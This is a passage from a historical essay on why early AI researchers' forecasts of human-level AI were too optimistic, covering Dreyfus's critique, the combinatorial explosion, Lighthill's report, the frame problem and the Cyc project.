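2. These tasks lie on a continuous path to everything else that people do with their minds, so the programs have already covered part of the distance.
3. More work of the same kind will cover the rest at least as quickly.
4. Human-level AI will therefore arrive, and progress so far indicates roughly when.

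Researchers had good evidence for the first step and usually left the third unstated. Feigenbaum and Feldman defended the second on the grounds that nobody had ever demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". That is a reasonable reply to the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it is no reason to expect it by 1980, because a path without any insurmountable hurdle can still be extremely long.

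Dreyfus briefly considered that the path might be continuous but grow steeper, just as accelerating an object becomes harder as it approaches the speed of light. He preferred the explanation that there was a gap no digital computer could cross. This claim was much stronger than he needed, because a forecast that assumes steady progress will be too early even if progress merely slows down.

### When small successes support a forecast

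Extrapolation is sometimes justified. Engineers test small models of ships and aircraft because they know how the forces change with size. A forecaster can likewise extrapolate from a program's results if the method stays the same and tests on problems of several sizes show how quickly performance declines as the problems grow.

Suppose Winograd had tested SHRDLU with vocabularies of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words, and it had handled 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of sentences correctly. Losing five percentage points with each doubling would suggest about 75% at 3,200 words. A forecast for 50,000 words would be much riskier, because it would assume that the same decline continued through four more doublings. If Winograd had needed to rewrite the program each time, the figures would mostly have measured his own work. And if all the extra words had been about blocks, the results would have been little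 help in predicting how well SHRDLU could handle newspapers.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of this kind for language or general problem solving in the 1960s. Winograd's figures were for one vocabulary in one small world. Ernst and Newell gave GPS eleven kinds of task, but chose easy examples and did not make them steadily harder. Machine translation came closest to a full-scale test. Winograd (1973) called it the only attempt to handle large portions of language, and noted that the methods soon proved inadequate.

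Chess later provided a good example of how to forecast progress in a small domain. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs tested versions of his program Belle against each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points on average, with smaller gains at greater depths. From those results and an estimate of how fast computers would improve, a researcher could sensibly forecast when a program would beat the world champion, though not when one could do an unrelated task such as writing a sick-leave policy.

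### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus argued that AI had already begun to stall. He divided the research into four fields and compared what researchers had achieved with what they had expected. The table summarises his evidence.

| Field | Early success | Difficulties by 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at a simplified chess on a board of six squares by six | Programs used the full board but still played badly; a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960 |
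| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist, GPS and a program by Herbert Gelernter of IBM that proved school geometry theorems | Newell wrote in 1962 that most problems in organising such programs were still at least partly unsolved |
| Translation | A mechanical dictionary by 1954 | Government agencies had spent about $16 million, but programs still could not choose the right word from its context |
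| Pattern recognition | Programs that read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters | People usually had to choose the features that a program looked for; a machine that could read any printed page, which one researcher had promised in 1957 within about two years, was not in sight |

The pattern of early success followed by stalled progress fits translation best. Dreyfus admitted that pattern recognition had no simple early successes, so only three of the four fields followed that course. His evidence covers ten years at most. That is enough to show that researchers had missed their own deadlines, but a few years without improvement are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

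Dreyfus held that digital computers cannot tolerate ambiguity or see at once what is essential, as people do, or have the dim awareness of the whole board that he attributed to chess players. He therefore expected programs to do well at logic and draughts, to make only limited progress at chess, and to fail at ordinary language and the recognition of varied patterns.

### Papert's reply and the game against Mac Hack

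Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), he accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong. He complained that Dreyfus had relied on an anthology of the earliest papers and mistaken the gap in his own reading for stagnation in the field. Papert pointed out that early aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later contributors to aviation might be metallurgists who could do neither. An outsider who judged each of them by whether he had produced a better aeroplane would also think that aviation had stopped progressing.

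Some of Papert's corrections are convincing. Dreyfus had explained the difference between draughts and chess partly by saying that a draughts program can explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. With only five choices at each move, that would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion sequences. At a microsecond each, choosing one move would take three years. Papert also defended Simon against the charge of hiding how badly his chess program played. Four months after the article that Dreyfus considered misleading, Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing programs mediocre.

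Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus never asked how large a computer a task might need. A program that failed on the "puny machines" of the 1950s might succeed on one with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the optimists, because Newell, Shaw and Simon did not say how they knew the extrapolation would be moderate.

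Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's report, that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about the sentence, but he had also used the weakness of those programs as evidence that AI was close to its limit, and within about two years a digital computer had beaten him. Papert credited much of Greenblatt's success to careful debugging and better programming tools. If he was right, at least part of the earlier stagnation in chess came from ordinary programming problems.

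### What digital computers have done since

Dreyfus was right to doubt the predicted dates, and he did so when many researchers were still confident. He was also right that success at logic and draughts was poor evidence that programs could learn to handle everyday language. Programs of the kind he criticised, with explicit rules and hand-written descriptions, never progressed from understanding sentences about the blocks world to understanding a newspaper.

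His claims about digital computers turned out to be false. Digital computers have since won at chess with Deep Blue and at Go with AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. They also let telephones recognise their owners' faces, and they run language models that translate well and can usually tell who "they" are in Winograd's sentences about the councilmen.

Dreyfus can be partly defended. He approvingly quoted Shannon's suggestion of a new type of computer, which would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Large neural networks fit that description fairly well, and nobody writes down the rules they use. But Dreyfus maintained that such a machine could not be a digital computer. He assumed that because a computer works in definite steps, everything it represents must be equally definite. A network's arithmetic is exact, yet the millions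 of numbers it adds and multiplies can together represent a vague resemblance between two faces.

### Whether the forecasters relied on small successes

Simon and Newell clearly based their predictions on existing programs. Three of the four predictions in the 1957 speech, those about chess, theorems and music, correspond to programs the speech cited as evidence, although the program corresponding to chess played draughts. The 1958 remark about "moderate extrapolation" makes this reasoning explicit. A single success in each field doesn't establish a rate of progress, so the programs cannot explain why the deadline was ten years instead of thirty.

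Gelernter gave an even clearer example in 1960. He wrote that three years earlier most people had thought his geometry program would not exist by 1960, but that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory "three years hence". He seems to have assumed that a much harder subject would take the same time as his own program had. Dreyfus noted that the prediction had already failed.

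The evidence for Minsky is less direct. His 1967 forecast comes from *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, a textbook mainly about what idealised machines can compute in principle, which gives no basis for predicting a date. But Slagle, Evans and Bobrow had all been his students, and in 1966 he had described the analogy and algebra programs in *Scientific American* as examples of what machines could already do. His students' programs probably encouraged him, although he did not base the forecast on any measurement of their progress. SHRDLU came too late to influence him or Simon.

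This explanation also helps account for the disagreement between optimists and sceptics. Shannon knew about the early programs as well as anyone and had high hopes for heuristic programming, but he did not conclude that machines cleverer than people would soon follow.

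## The combinatorial explosion, known but underestimated, 1956–1973

Success on small problems can be especially misleading when a program works by search. A program that solves a four-step problem in a second may need longer than the age of the universe for a twenty-step problem of the same kind. Early AI researchers often wrote about this growth in search time. Their mistake was subtler than a common account suggests, in which they had not noticed the growth and thought that larger problems only needed faster computers.

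### How the number of possibilities grows

If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has to examine about *b* to the power *d* sequences. With thirty choices, as in chess, each extra step multiplies the work by thirty, so six steps give 729 million sequences and eight give about 656 billion.

Faster computers therefore help surprisingly little. With 30 choices at each step, a computer ten times as fast can search only about 0.7 steps further in the same time (the *x* for which 30ˣ = 10). With ten choices it could search exactly one step further, and with three choices about two.

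A program can shorten its search by skipping moves that cannot affect its decision, a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program playing White has examined every reply to one move and found that Black's best reply leaves White slightly ahead. It then considers a second move and finds that one of Black's replies wins White's queen. It can reject this second move without examining Black's other replies, because White already has a better move.

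Pruning eliminates the most work when the program examines the best move first in every position. According to a formula that the Chessprogramming wiki credits to Michael Levin in 1961, the number of final positions to examine then falls from *b* to the power *d* to about twice *b* to the power *d*/2, when *d* is even. With thirty choices and eight steps, that is about 1.6 million instead of 656 billion. Halving the exponent lets a program look about twice as far ahead for similar work. Real programs prune less because they cannot always tell which move is best before searching.

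The table shows how much further a faster computer can look in chess. A ply is one move by one player.

| Speed of the new computer | Extra plies without pruning | Extra plies with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times as fast | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 times as fast | 4.1 | 8.1 |

*Do Faster Computers Help?*, a page of teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin, gives the same figures for a search without pruning: a thousandfold increase in speed adds two plies, and a millionfold increase adds four. It advises programmers to use knowledge of the problem to make the search smaller.

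### What researchers knew

Before the field had a name, Shannon estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) that a move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of forty moves on each side gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine checking one of these every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, a large understatement, since his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Looking only three moves ahead for each side would still mean checking a billion positions, which would take over sixteen minutes a move at the same speed.

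Shannon concluded that a good program would have to be selective, following up checks and captures and ignoring pointless moves. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Yet this did not make Shannon pessimistic. He thought that in chess "a little selection goes a long way", and in the same article he listed machines that translate languages, orchestrate melodies and make logical deductions as possible developments "in the immediate future".

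In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues called exhaustive search inefficient and wanted a way to measure efficiency, which they thought would require a theory of how complex different functions are. Shannon and McCarthy already had some partial results. A year later, Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the Logic Theorist as a way to avoid a blind search that would take thousands of years.

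In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky repeated Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰ for chess and gave 10⁴⁰ for draughts. He noted that even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to search chess completely. He wrote that hardware alone could not be expected to solve all the problems. He also told readers they were on the threshold of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and quite possibly dominate.

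The mathematician Richard Bellman, an expert on this kind of growth, objected to the forecasts. He had recently coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" for the way some calculations grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 1958 Simon and Newell replied to a letter from him, which they summarised as calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". He may have had the combinatorial explosion in mind, but his expertise alone does not establish that.

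So ignorance of the explosion cannot explain the early forecasts. Knowledge of it also doesn't separate the optimists from the sceptics, since Minsky and the more cautious Shannon used the same number.

### Why heuristics seemed to be enough

Researchers used heuristics to contain the explosion, and their main mistake was to expect a few general ones to keep working as problems grew. They saw little sign of this on small problems. A heuristic that keeps only five of thirty choices at each step leaves just 625 sequences on a four-step problem, but nearly ten million on a ten-step problem and about 95 trillion on a twenty-step one.

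A heuristic also has more chances to go wrong on a long problem. Suppose a problem has only one solution, and the heuristic keeps the correct choice 95% of the time at each step. It keeps the whole solution about 81% of the time on a four-step problem, but 36% of the time on a twenty-step problem and 13% on a forty-step one. A researcher who had tested it only on short problems could reasonably think it worked well.

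Newell and Simon described this limit themselves in their 1975 lecture. They said that making a program generate only plausible moves usually slows the branching without preventing it, so that the explosion is "only postponed". They made an exception for unusually well-structured problems, such as solving AX + B = CX + D for X. A program that knows algebra can subtract CX from both sides, then subtract B, then divide by A − C. It has only one sensible choice at each step, so the number of paths does not grow with the number of steps.

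The algebra program avoids the combinatorial explosion because people gave it the right knowledge about algebra. GPS depended on people for such knowledge in each new subject. When Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" was necessary, they had very little evidence about how well a general method would do on harder problems without this help. By 1975, Newell and Simon had twenty years of experience with search.

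### Resolution

Hopes for a general method revived in 1965, when the logician J. A. Robinson published resolution, a new way to prove theorems by computer. Its single rule lets a program conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C", because B must be true if A is false, and C must be true if A is true.

To prove something, the program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose it knows that everyone with a ticket may enter and that Ada has a ticket, and has to prove that Ada may enter. It proceeds as follows:

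1. It rewrites the general statement as "*x* has no ticket, or *x* may enter", where *x* can be anyone.
2. It adds the assumption that Ada may not enter.
3. It matches "*x* may enter" with "Ada may not enter" by letting *x* be Ada. These cancel, leaving "Ada has no ticket".
4. This contradicts the fact that Ada has a ticket, so the assumption was false and Ada may enter.

Robinson proved that resolution is complete for first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" or "some" things. If a conclusion follows from the facts, a program that keeps applying resolution systematically will eventually find a contradiction between the facts and the conclusion's negation. This made it seem possible to write down facts about any subject as logical statements and have one program reason about them all. In the late 1960s Cordell Green used resolution in programs that answered questions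 and planned actions.

However, the rule does not indicate which statements to combine. Suppose a program starts with ten statements and every pair yields one new statement. After one round it has 55, after two it has 1,495, and after three it has more than a million. Most pairs do not combine, so the number of statements grew more slowly in real programs, but they still typically failed once a proof involved more than a few dozen facts.

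Irrelevant facts made the explosion worse. A person working out whether Ada may enter can ignore the price of fish, but a resolution program may spend time combining it with other facts. Researchers reduced this waste, for example by requiring every step to use the assumption or something derived from it, but the number of statements still tended to explode on harder problems. If the conclusion does not follow, the program may run for ever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can avoid this for every statement of first-order logic.

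Resolution came too late to influence Simon and Newell's forecasts, or Good's up to 1965. It could have encouraged Minsky in 1967, but he preferred approaches other than formal logic. It is better evidence that researchers who knew about the explosion could still hope the next general method would control it.

### What Cook and Karp proved

In the early 1970s computer scientists developed much of the theory of calculation that the Dartmouth proposers had wanted. In 1971 Stephen Cook studied problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. A check is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. For a problem of size 50, the cube is 125,000, whereas exponential growth of 2⁵⁰ gives about a quadrillion.

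One such problem is satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether the letters in a logical formula, such as "(P or Q) and (not P, or R)", can each be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking one assignment is easy, but fifty letters have 2⁵⁰ possible assignments. Cook proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly into a satisfiability problem. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore solve all those problems quickly.

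Problems with this property are called NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp listed 21 of them, including satisfiability, a version of job scheduling, and finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. A fast method for any of the 21 would give a fast method for them all. Neither Cook nor Karp proved that no such method exists, but most computer scientists came to believe it, partly because people had tried and failed to find fast methods for so many of these problems.

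If P ≠ NP, no general heuristic can solve every NP-complete problem quickly and correctly. This counts against the most ambitious version of the early hope, but the forecasters could not have known it because they all gave their dates before Cook published. They had to judge from experience how far their heuristics would extend.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so it does not show that AI had reached a permanent limit. A method that is hopelessly slow on some problems may be fast on most of the problems people want to solve. KurzweilAI's *New Methods of Solving Combinatorial-explosion Problems* (2005), a summary of research at Cornell University, gives the example of an airline schedule with 10,000 variables. Sometimes fixing just twelve of them in the right way makes the rest easy. If each variable had two possible values, a program that knew which twelve to fix would have to try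 at most 4,096 combinations, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A program also may not need a perfect answer. *Scaling-up AI Systems* (Selman, Gomes and Williams, 2017) places deep learning among the NP-complete problems, and chess and Go in classes that computer scientists generally consider even harder. The classifications of the games apply to perfect play on larger and larger boards. Computers beat the best human players without solving either game. People also manage without perfect answers. Someone who draws up a school timetable, for example, rarely finds the best one possible and does not need to.

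### Lighthill's diagnosis and McCarthy's answer

James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, made the best-known claim that researchers had overlooked the explosion. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of AI to help it decide which research to fund. He spent two months on his survey, which appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) alongside replies from other scientists.

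In his third section, "Past disappointments", Lighthill gave "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as one general cause of these. He was concerned with self-organising systems that use a large store of knowledge. He defined the explosion by how fast the number of ways to group the items in the store increases as it grows, not by how many steps ahead a program looks. For example, 100 facts form 161,700 groups of three, while 1,000 facts form about 166 million. With ten times as many facts, a program that considered every such group would have about a thousand times as much work.

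Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion explained failures in several areas. Programs that learned to recognise speech seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. He reported that the people most involved in theorem proving now emphasised how rapidly the explosion cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. He admired Winograd's SHRDLU, but it had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about blocks. He expected the explosion to oppose "violently" any extension to a much wider subject.

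He accepted that heuristics worked, but defined them as large amounts of stored human knowledge about a type of problem. In chess, he argued, people supplied the intelligence by writing the formula that scores positions, while the computer supplied speed and reliability. He therefore called the need for heuristics "a serious setback to more extreme versions of the AI philosophy". He reported that students of this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a highly general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge effectively, and none had been built by the century's end.

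Some scientists evidently disagreed. Lighthill mentioned letters he received in 1972 from unnamed "able and respected scientists", suggesting that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. The explosion was a familiar topic in AI by then, but knowing about it had not made everyone cautious.

McCarthy replied in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. He complained that Lighthill had used "heuristic" in a non-standard way and had missed how difficult it was to represent knowledge in a program at all. He also disagreed about chess, where experiments had shown that the procedures for choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than the formula for scoring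 positions, because programs usually went wrong by failing to look at a line of play. But he conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about what general heuristics for theorem proving could do.

The articles by Shannon and Minsky show that McCarthy was right about the history, but his reply does not quite answer Lighthill's charge. Lighthill had accused researchers of failing to recognise the *implications* of the explosion, and trusting general heuristics too much is a failure of that kind. McCarthy's concession is therefore close to Lighthill's diagnosis, although McCarthy thought that only some people had been overoptimistic, and only briefly. Newell and Simon's hopes for general methods suggest that the overoptimism lasted longer and was more widespread than he thought.

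### How some huge searches became practical

By the mid-1970s some researchers had become too pessimistic about search in chess. Newell and Simon said in 1975 that experience had made brute force "a much less promising direction" than it had once seemed, although they knew of nothing in theory that ruled it out. McCarthy thought master-level play would probably require programs to recognise general patterns of pieces. But in the 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, faster computers and more efficient searching helped programs that examined every move overtake the selective kind Shannon had preferred.

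Chess suited this approach because a program does not have to search to the end of the game. Ken Thompson's tests of Belle showed that each extra ply of search made a program noticeably stronger. The computation required grew exponentially with depth, but computers also became exponentially faster, and chess programs improved fairly steadily until Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Go was much harder to search this way, because a player has roughly 250 legal moves per turn and positions are difficult to score by formula. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to guide its search. One network suggested a few promising moves and another estimated who was likely to win. The program learned from games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely from its own games. In chess it beat Stockfish,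 then one of the strongest programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

This partly answers Lighthill's point about heuristics. AlphaZero still needed a great deal of knowledge about each game, but people gave it only the rules and a general method for learning the rest. Minsky had proposed in 1961 that programs should use earlier experience to direct their searches, so the idea was available to the early optimists. They lacked a way for programs to learn good enough guidance, and computers that could play the millions of practice games this required.

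Minsky had also considered hill-climbing, a simple form of the method that now trains large neural networks. A hill-climbing program makes small changes to its settings and keeps those that improve its performance. He saw that the effort of finding the best direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings, which avoids the combinatorial explosion. But he expected that in most difficult problems small changes would make no difference, and the program would wander aimlessly. He also doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough. Large neural networks have turned out to be much easier to improve by small steps than he had reason to expect.

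## The frame problem and commonsense knowledge, 1960–1995

Programmers give a chess program every fact it needs about chess, even if it searches badly, but a program that translates ordinary English lacks some of the facts it needs. Bar-Hillel (1960) showed this in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* with a four-sentence story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen," and ends with John very happy.

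Anyone translating "The box was in the pen" into French has to decide whether the pen is a writing tool or a playpen. Readers decide at once, mostly without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel argued that they can do this because they know roughly how big things are, and a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Readers also assume that the circumstances are ordinary and that the story is not a fairy tale.

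The neighbouring words are not enough to settle which meaning of "pen" is intended. A program that chose the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. In a 1949 memorandum that helped start research on machine translation, Warren Weaver had suggested that enough words on either side would always fix a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that the text leaves out, such as the size of a toy box, which a whole book about little John might never mention.

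Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should simply give the machine this knowledge. He thought the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on.

The chairs are a poor example of the difficulty, since a program can work out all those facts from the number eight with simple arithmetic. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might do so, but he knew of no serious proposal for making one draw such inferences when a person would. He also did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and conceded that a whole scientific article might contain none. Their frequency did not matter for his purpose, which was to persuade researchers that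 machine translations would need human editors.

### The frame problem

In 1958 McCarthy proposed a program, the Advice Taker, that would store facts as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. Bar-Hillel heard him present it and objected that it involved philosophical presuppositions. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), by McCarthy and Hayes, was partly a reply. McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. Most AI research had been about the heuristic part, which finds the solution to a problem. The epistemological part represents the world so that the solution follows from the facts. A program with perfect heuristics would still fail if the facts it needed were missing.

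Their notation, the situation calculus, gives a name to each successive state of the world. If *s* is a situation, then result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows when somebody performs action *a* in *s*. Two rules describe what happens when someone paints or moves a block:

- colour(*x*, *c*, result(paint(*x*, *c*), *s*)): after someone paints block *x* the colour *c*, it has that colour.
- position(*x*, *p*, result(move(*x*, *p*), *s*)): after someone moves block *x* to place *p*, it is there.

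Suppose somebody paints a red block blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A person would conclude that the block in the garden is blue. Now suppose a program has only two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its location. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, the program can prove that the block is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the block changed its colour.

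The program also needs "frame axioms", rules about what stays the same. McCarthy (1987), in a draft abstract, *The Frame Problem Today*, described the ones for this example in words:

1. Moving a block does not change the colour of any block.
2. Moving a block does not change the position of any other block.
3. Painting a block does not change the position of any block.
4. Painting a block does not change the colour of any other block.

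The first of these rules is that moving an object doesn't change any object's colour. In symbols, if colour(*y*, *c*, *s*), then colour(*y*, *c*, result(move(*x*, *p*), *s*)). Two actions and two properties need four such rules, and *m* actions and *n* properties need about *m* times *n*. The figures in the table are for actions that each change one property. The frame problem is how to avoid writing all these rules.

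| Kinds of action | Properties | Rules about what changes | Rules about what stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

McCarthy and Hayes came across the frame problem while trying to prove that a person can look up a telephone number and then make a call. The proof failed until they added the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking in the directory. They also noticed a separate difficulty, which is that nobody can list in advance every reason the call may fail, such as a missing page, an inked-out number or a telephone system that is out of order.

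The number of frame axioms grows much more slowly than the number of action sequences in a search. A thousand actions and a thousand properties need a million rules, which would be tedious but not impossible to write. Many programmers avoided writing them. In STRIPS, for example, an action changed only the facts listed for it, and all other facts stayed the same. The frame problem mainly troubled researchers who, like McCarthy, wanted a program to prove the results of its actions in logic. Simon and Newell did not rely on such proofs, so the frame problem cannot explain much of the error in their forecasts.

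### A loaded gun

An obvious remedy is to let the program assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless it has evidence otherwise. Standard logic cannot express this, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. But a program told that the block landed in paint has to withdraw its conclusion that the block kept its colour. Researchers therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a program can withdraw conclusions. In McCarthy's version, any fact that an action changes counts as abnormal, and the program assumes no more abnormality than it has to.

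Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested nonmonotonic logic on a story that became famous as the Yale shooting problem. McDermott had made fun of wishful names for programs ten years earlier. In the story, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a living man. The rules are that loading a gun makes it loaded and that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills him. The man should die, but the logic also allows a version of events in which he survives.

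| Event | Expected version | Unexpected version |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded (abnormal) |
| Shoot | The man dies (abnormal) | The man survives |

Each version contains a single abnormality, and the program cannot remove it without creating another. It can draw only conclusions that hold in both versions, so it cannot determine whether the man is alive. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other nonmonotonic logics.

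Yoav Shoham suggested preferring the version of events in which abnormal things happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this preference would be less sensible if several years passed before the shot. They also argued that relying on it would make it the real theory of how people reason, and that the logic would add little.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a simpler solution, which Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set out in three steps:

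1. For each property, list every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false.
2. Assume that the lists are complete.
3. Combine them into one rule. The property holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. Otherwise it does not hold.

For example, an object is broken after an action if it is fragile and the action was dropping it, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. The rule can omit the thousands of actions that never break or repair anything, such as electing a prime minister. With a thousand actions and a thousand properties, a programmer writes a thousand such rules, a thousand more about when each action is possible, and some statements that keep the actions distinct. In the shooting story, waiting is not on the list of actions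 that unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the man dies.

The solution works only if the programmer has thought of every relevant action and each action has a definite result. Researchers later relaxed some of these conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers saw a deeper problem. In 1978 Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly accurate as it acts, and in 1983 Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider. The encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The teapot stays where it was, but a spoon in the cup moves with it. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and reach the shelf underneath, which matters more if it is cleaning the cupboard.

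A robot with millions of beliefs cannot check all of them whenever it moves its arm, so it has to consider only the relevant ones. But Fodor argued that almost any belief can be relevant to any other. He said the robot shared Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking. Dreyfus argued that a programmer who wrote rules for recognising the context would need a wider context in which to apply them, which would need its own rules, and so on.

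McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too. Fodor answered that this does not explain how they decide what to ignore. Fodor's answer is fair if the aim is to understand the mind, but McDermott's point matters more for forecasting, because an engineer needs only a method that ignores the right things about as often as people do. In 1983, however, nobody had a method that worked nearly that well outside small domains, and the early forecasters had not allowed for the time needed to find one.

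### Cyc

In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat set out to write something like Bar-Hillel's universal encyclopedia. He and Mary Shepherd started the project, Cyc, at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) expected it to take about a decade. They thought expert systems were brittle, and slow to add rules to, because they lacked general knowledge. They also thought that the more a program knew, the easier it would be to teach. Someone adding a new fact could find a similar one, copy it and change the details. The program could also help by drawing analogies. If it knew that fighting a disease is like fighting a war, it could take a rule about sending infiltrators behind enemy lines and suggest that somebody look for a medical equivalent.

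Cyc's staff wrote down what the authors of an encyclopedia assume their readers already know. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives these examples among others:

- People have to be awake to eat.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.
- You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts.

Such statements have exceptions. The one about hearts, for example, is false during heart surgery, so the staff recorded the contexts in which each statement holds. They also looked for ways to write fewer statements. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and the staff added a general rule that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. This saved them from writing about a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

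In 1986 Lenat estimated that finishing Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The table compares the estimate with what happened. The last row combines figures from the 2023 obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* and Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc*, which puts the cost at $200 million.

| | Rules or statements | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 1986 for the whole job | 250,000 to 500,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
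| Done by 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 |
| Done by the early 2020s | 25 to 30 million | About 2,000 |

Cyc's staff eventually did as much work as Lenat had thought necessary and wrote at least fifty times as many rules. The rule counts are only loosely comparable, because people counted different things at different times, and Lenat himself considered the exact number unimportant. But the amount the staff wrote was clearly not the reason Cyc fell short.

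The plan depended on a turning point at which Cyc would know enough to start learning mostly by itself, by reading. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might be finished in another five years. In 1995 Lenat wrote that it was "moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use. By then it contained the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had asked for, including the fact that an apple is not bigger than a person. But Liu found no evidence that it had ever become generally intelligent, and complained that the secrecy of Lenat's company made this harder to judge.

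Lenat recalled in 1995 that he and Shepherd had known they had little chance of success but had seen no alternative. Cyc had some practical uses. One prototype checked databases for nonsense, such as employees listed as hired before they were born.

### Whether the warnings changed anyone's forecast

Bar-Hillel's example came too late to affect the forecasts of 1957 and 1959. He had already called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States and Great Britain* of February 1959, written for the US Navy's research office. Oettinger (1963), another machine translation researcher, thought the criticism "too well known to bear repeating". Good in 1965 and Minsky in 1967 could therefore have taken it into account, but both still gave optimistic forecasts.

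Early AI researchers may have thought that Bar-Hillel's argument applied only to translation. He also made it easier to dismiss by claiming far more than he had shown. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which sense of "pen" was meant, and he considered it quite certain that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962). I. J. Good had another reason not to worry, because he expected his machine to learn meanings for itself.

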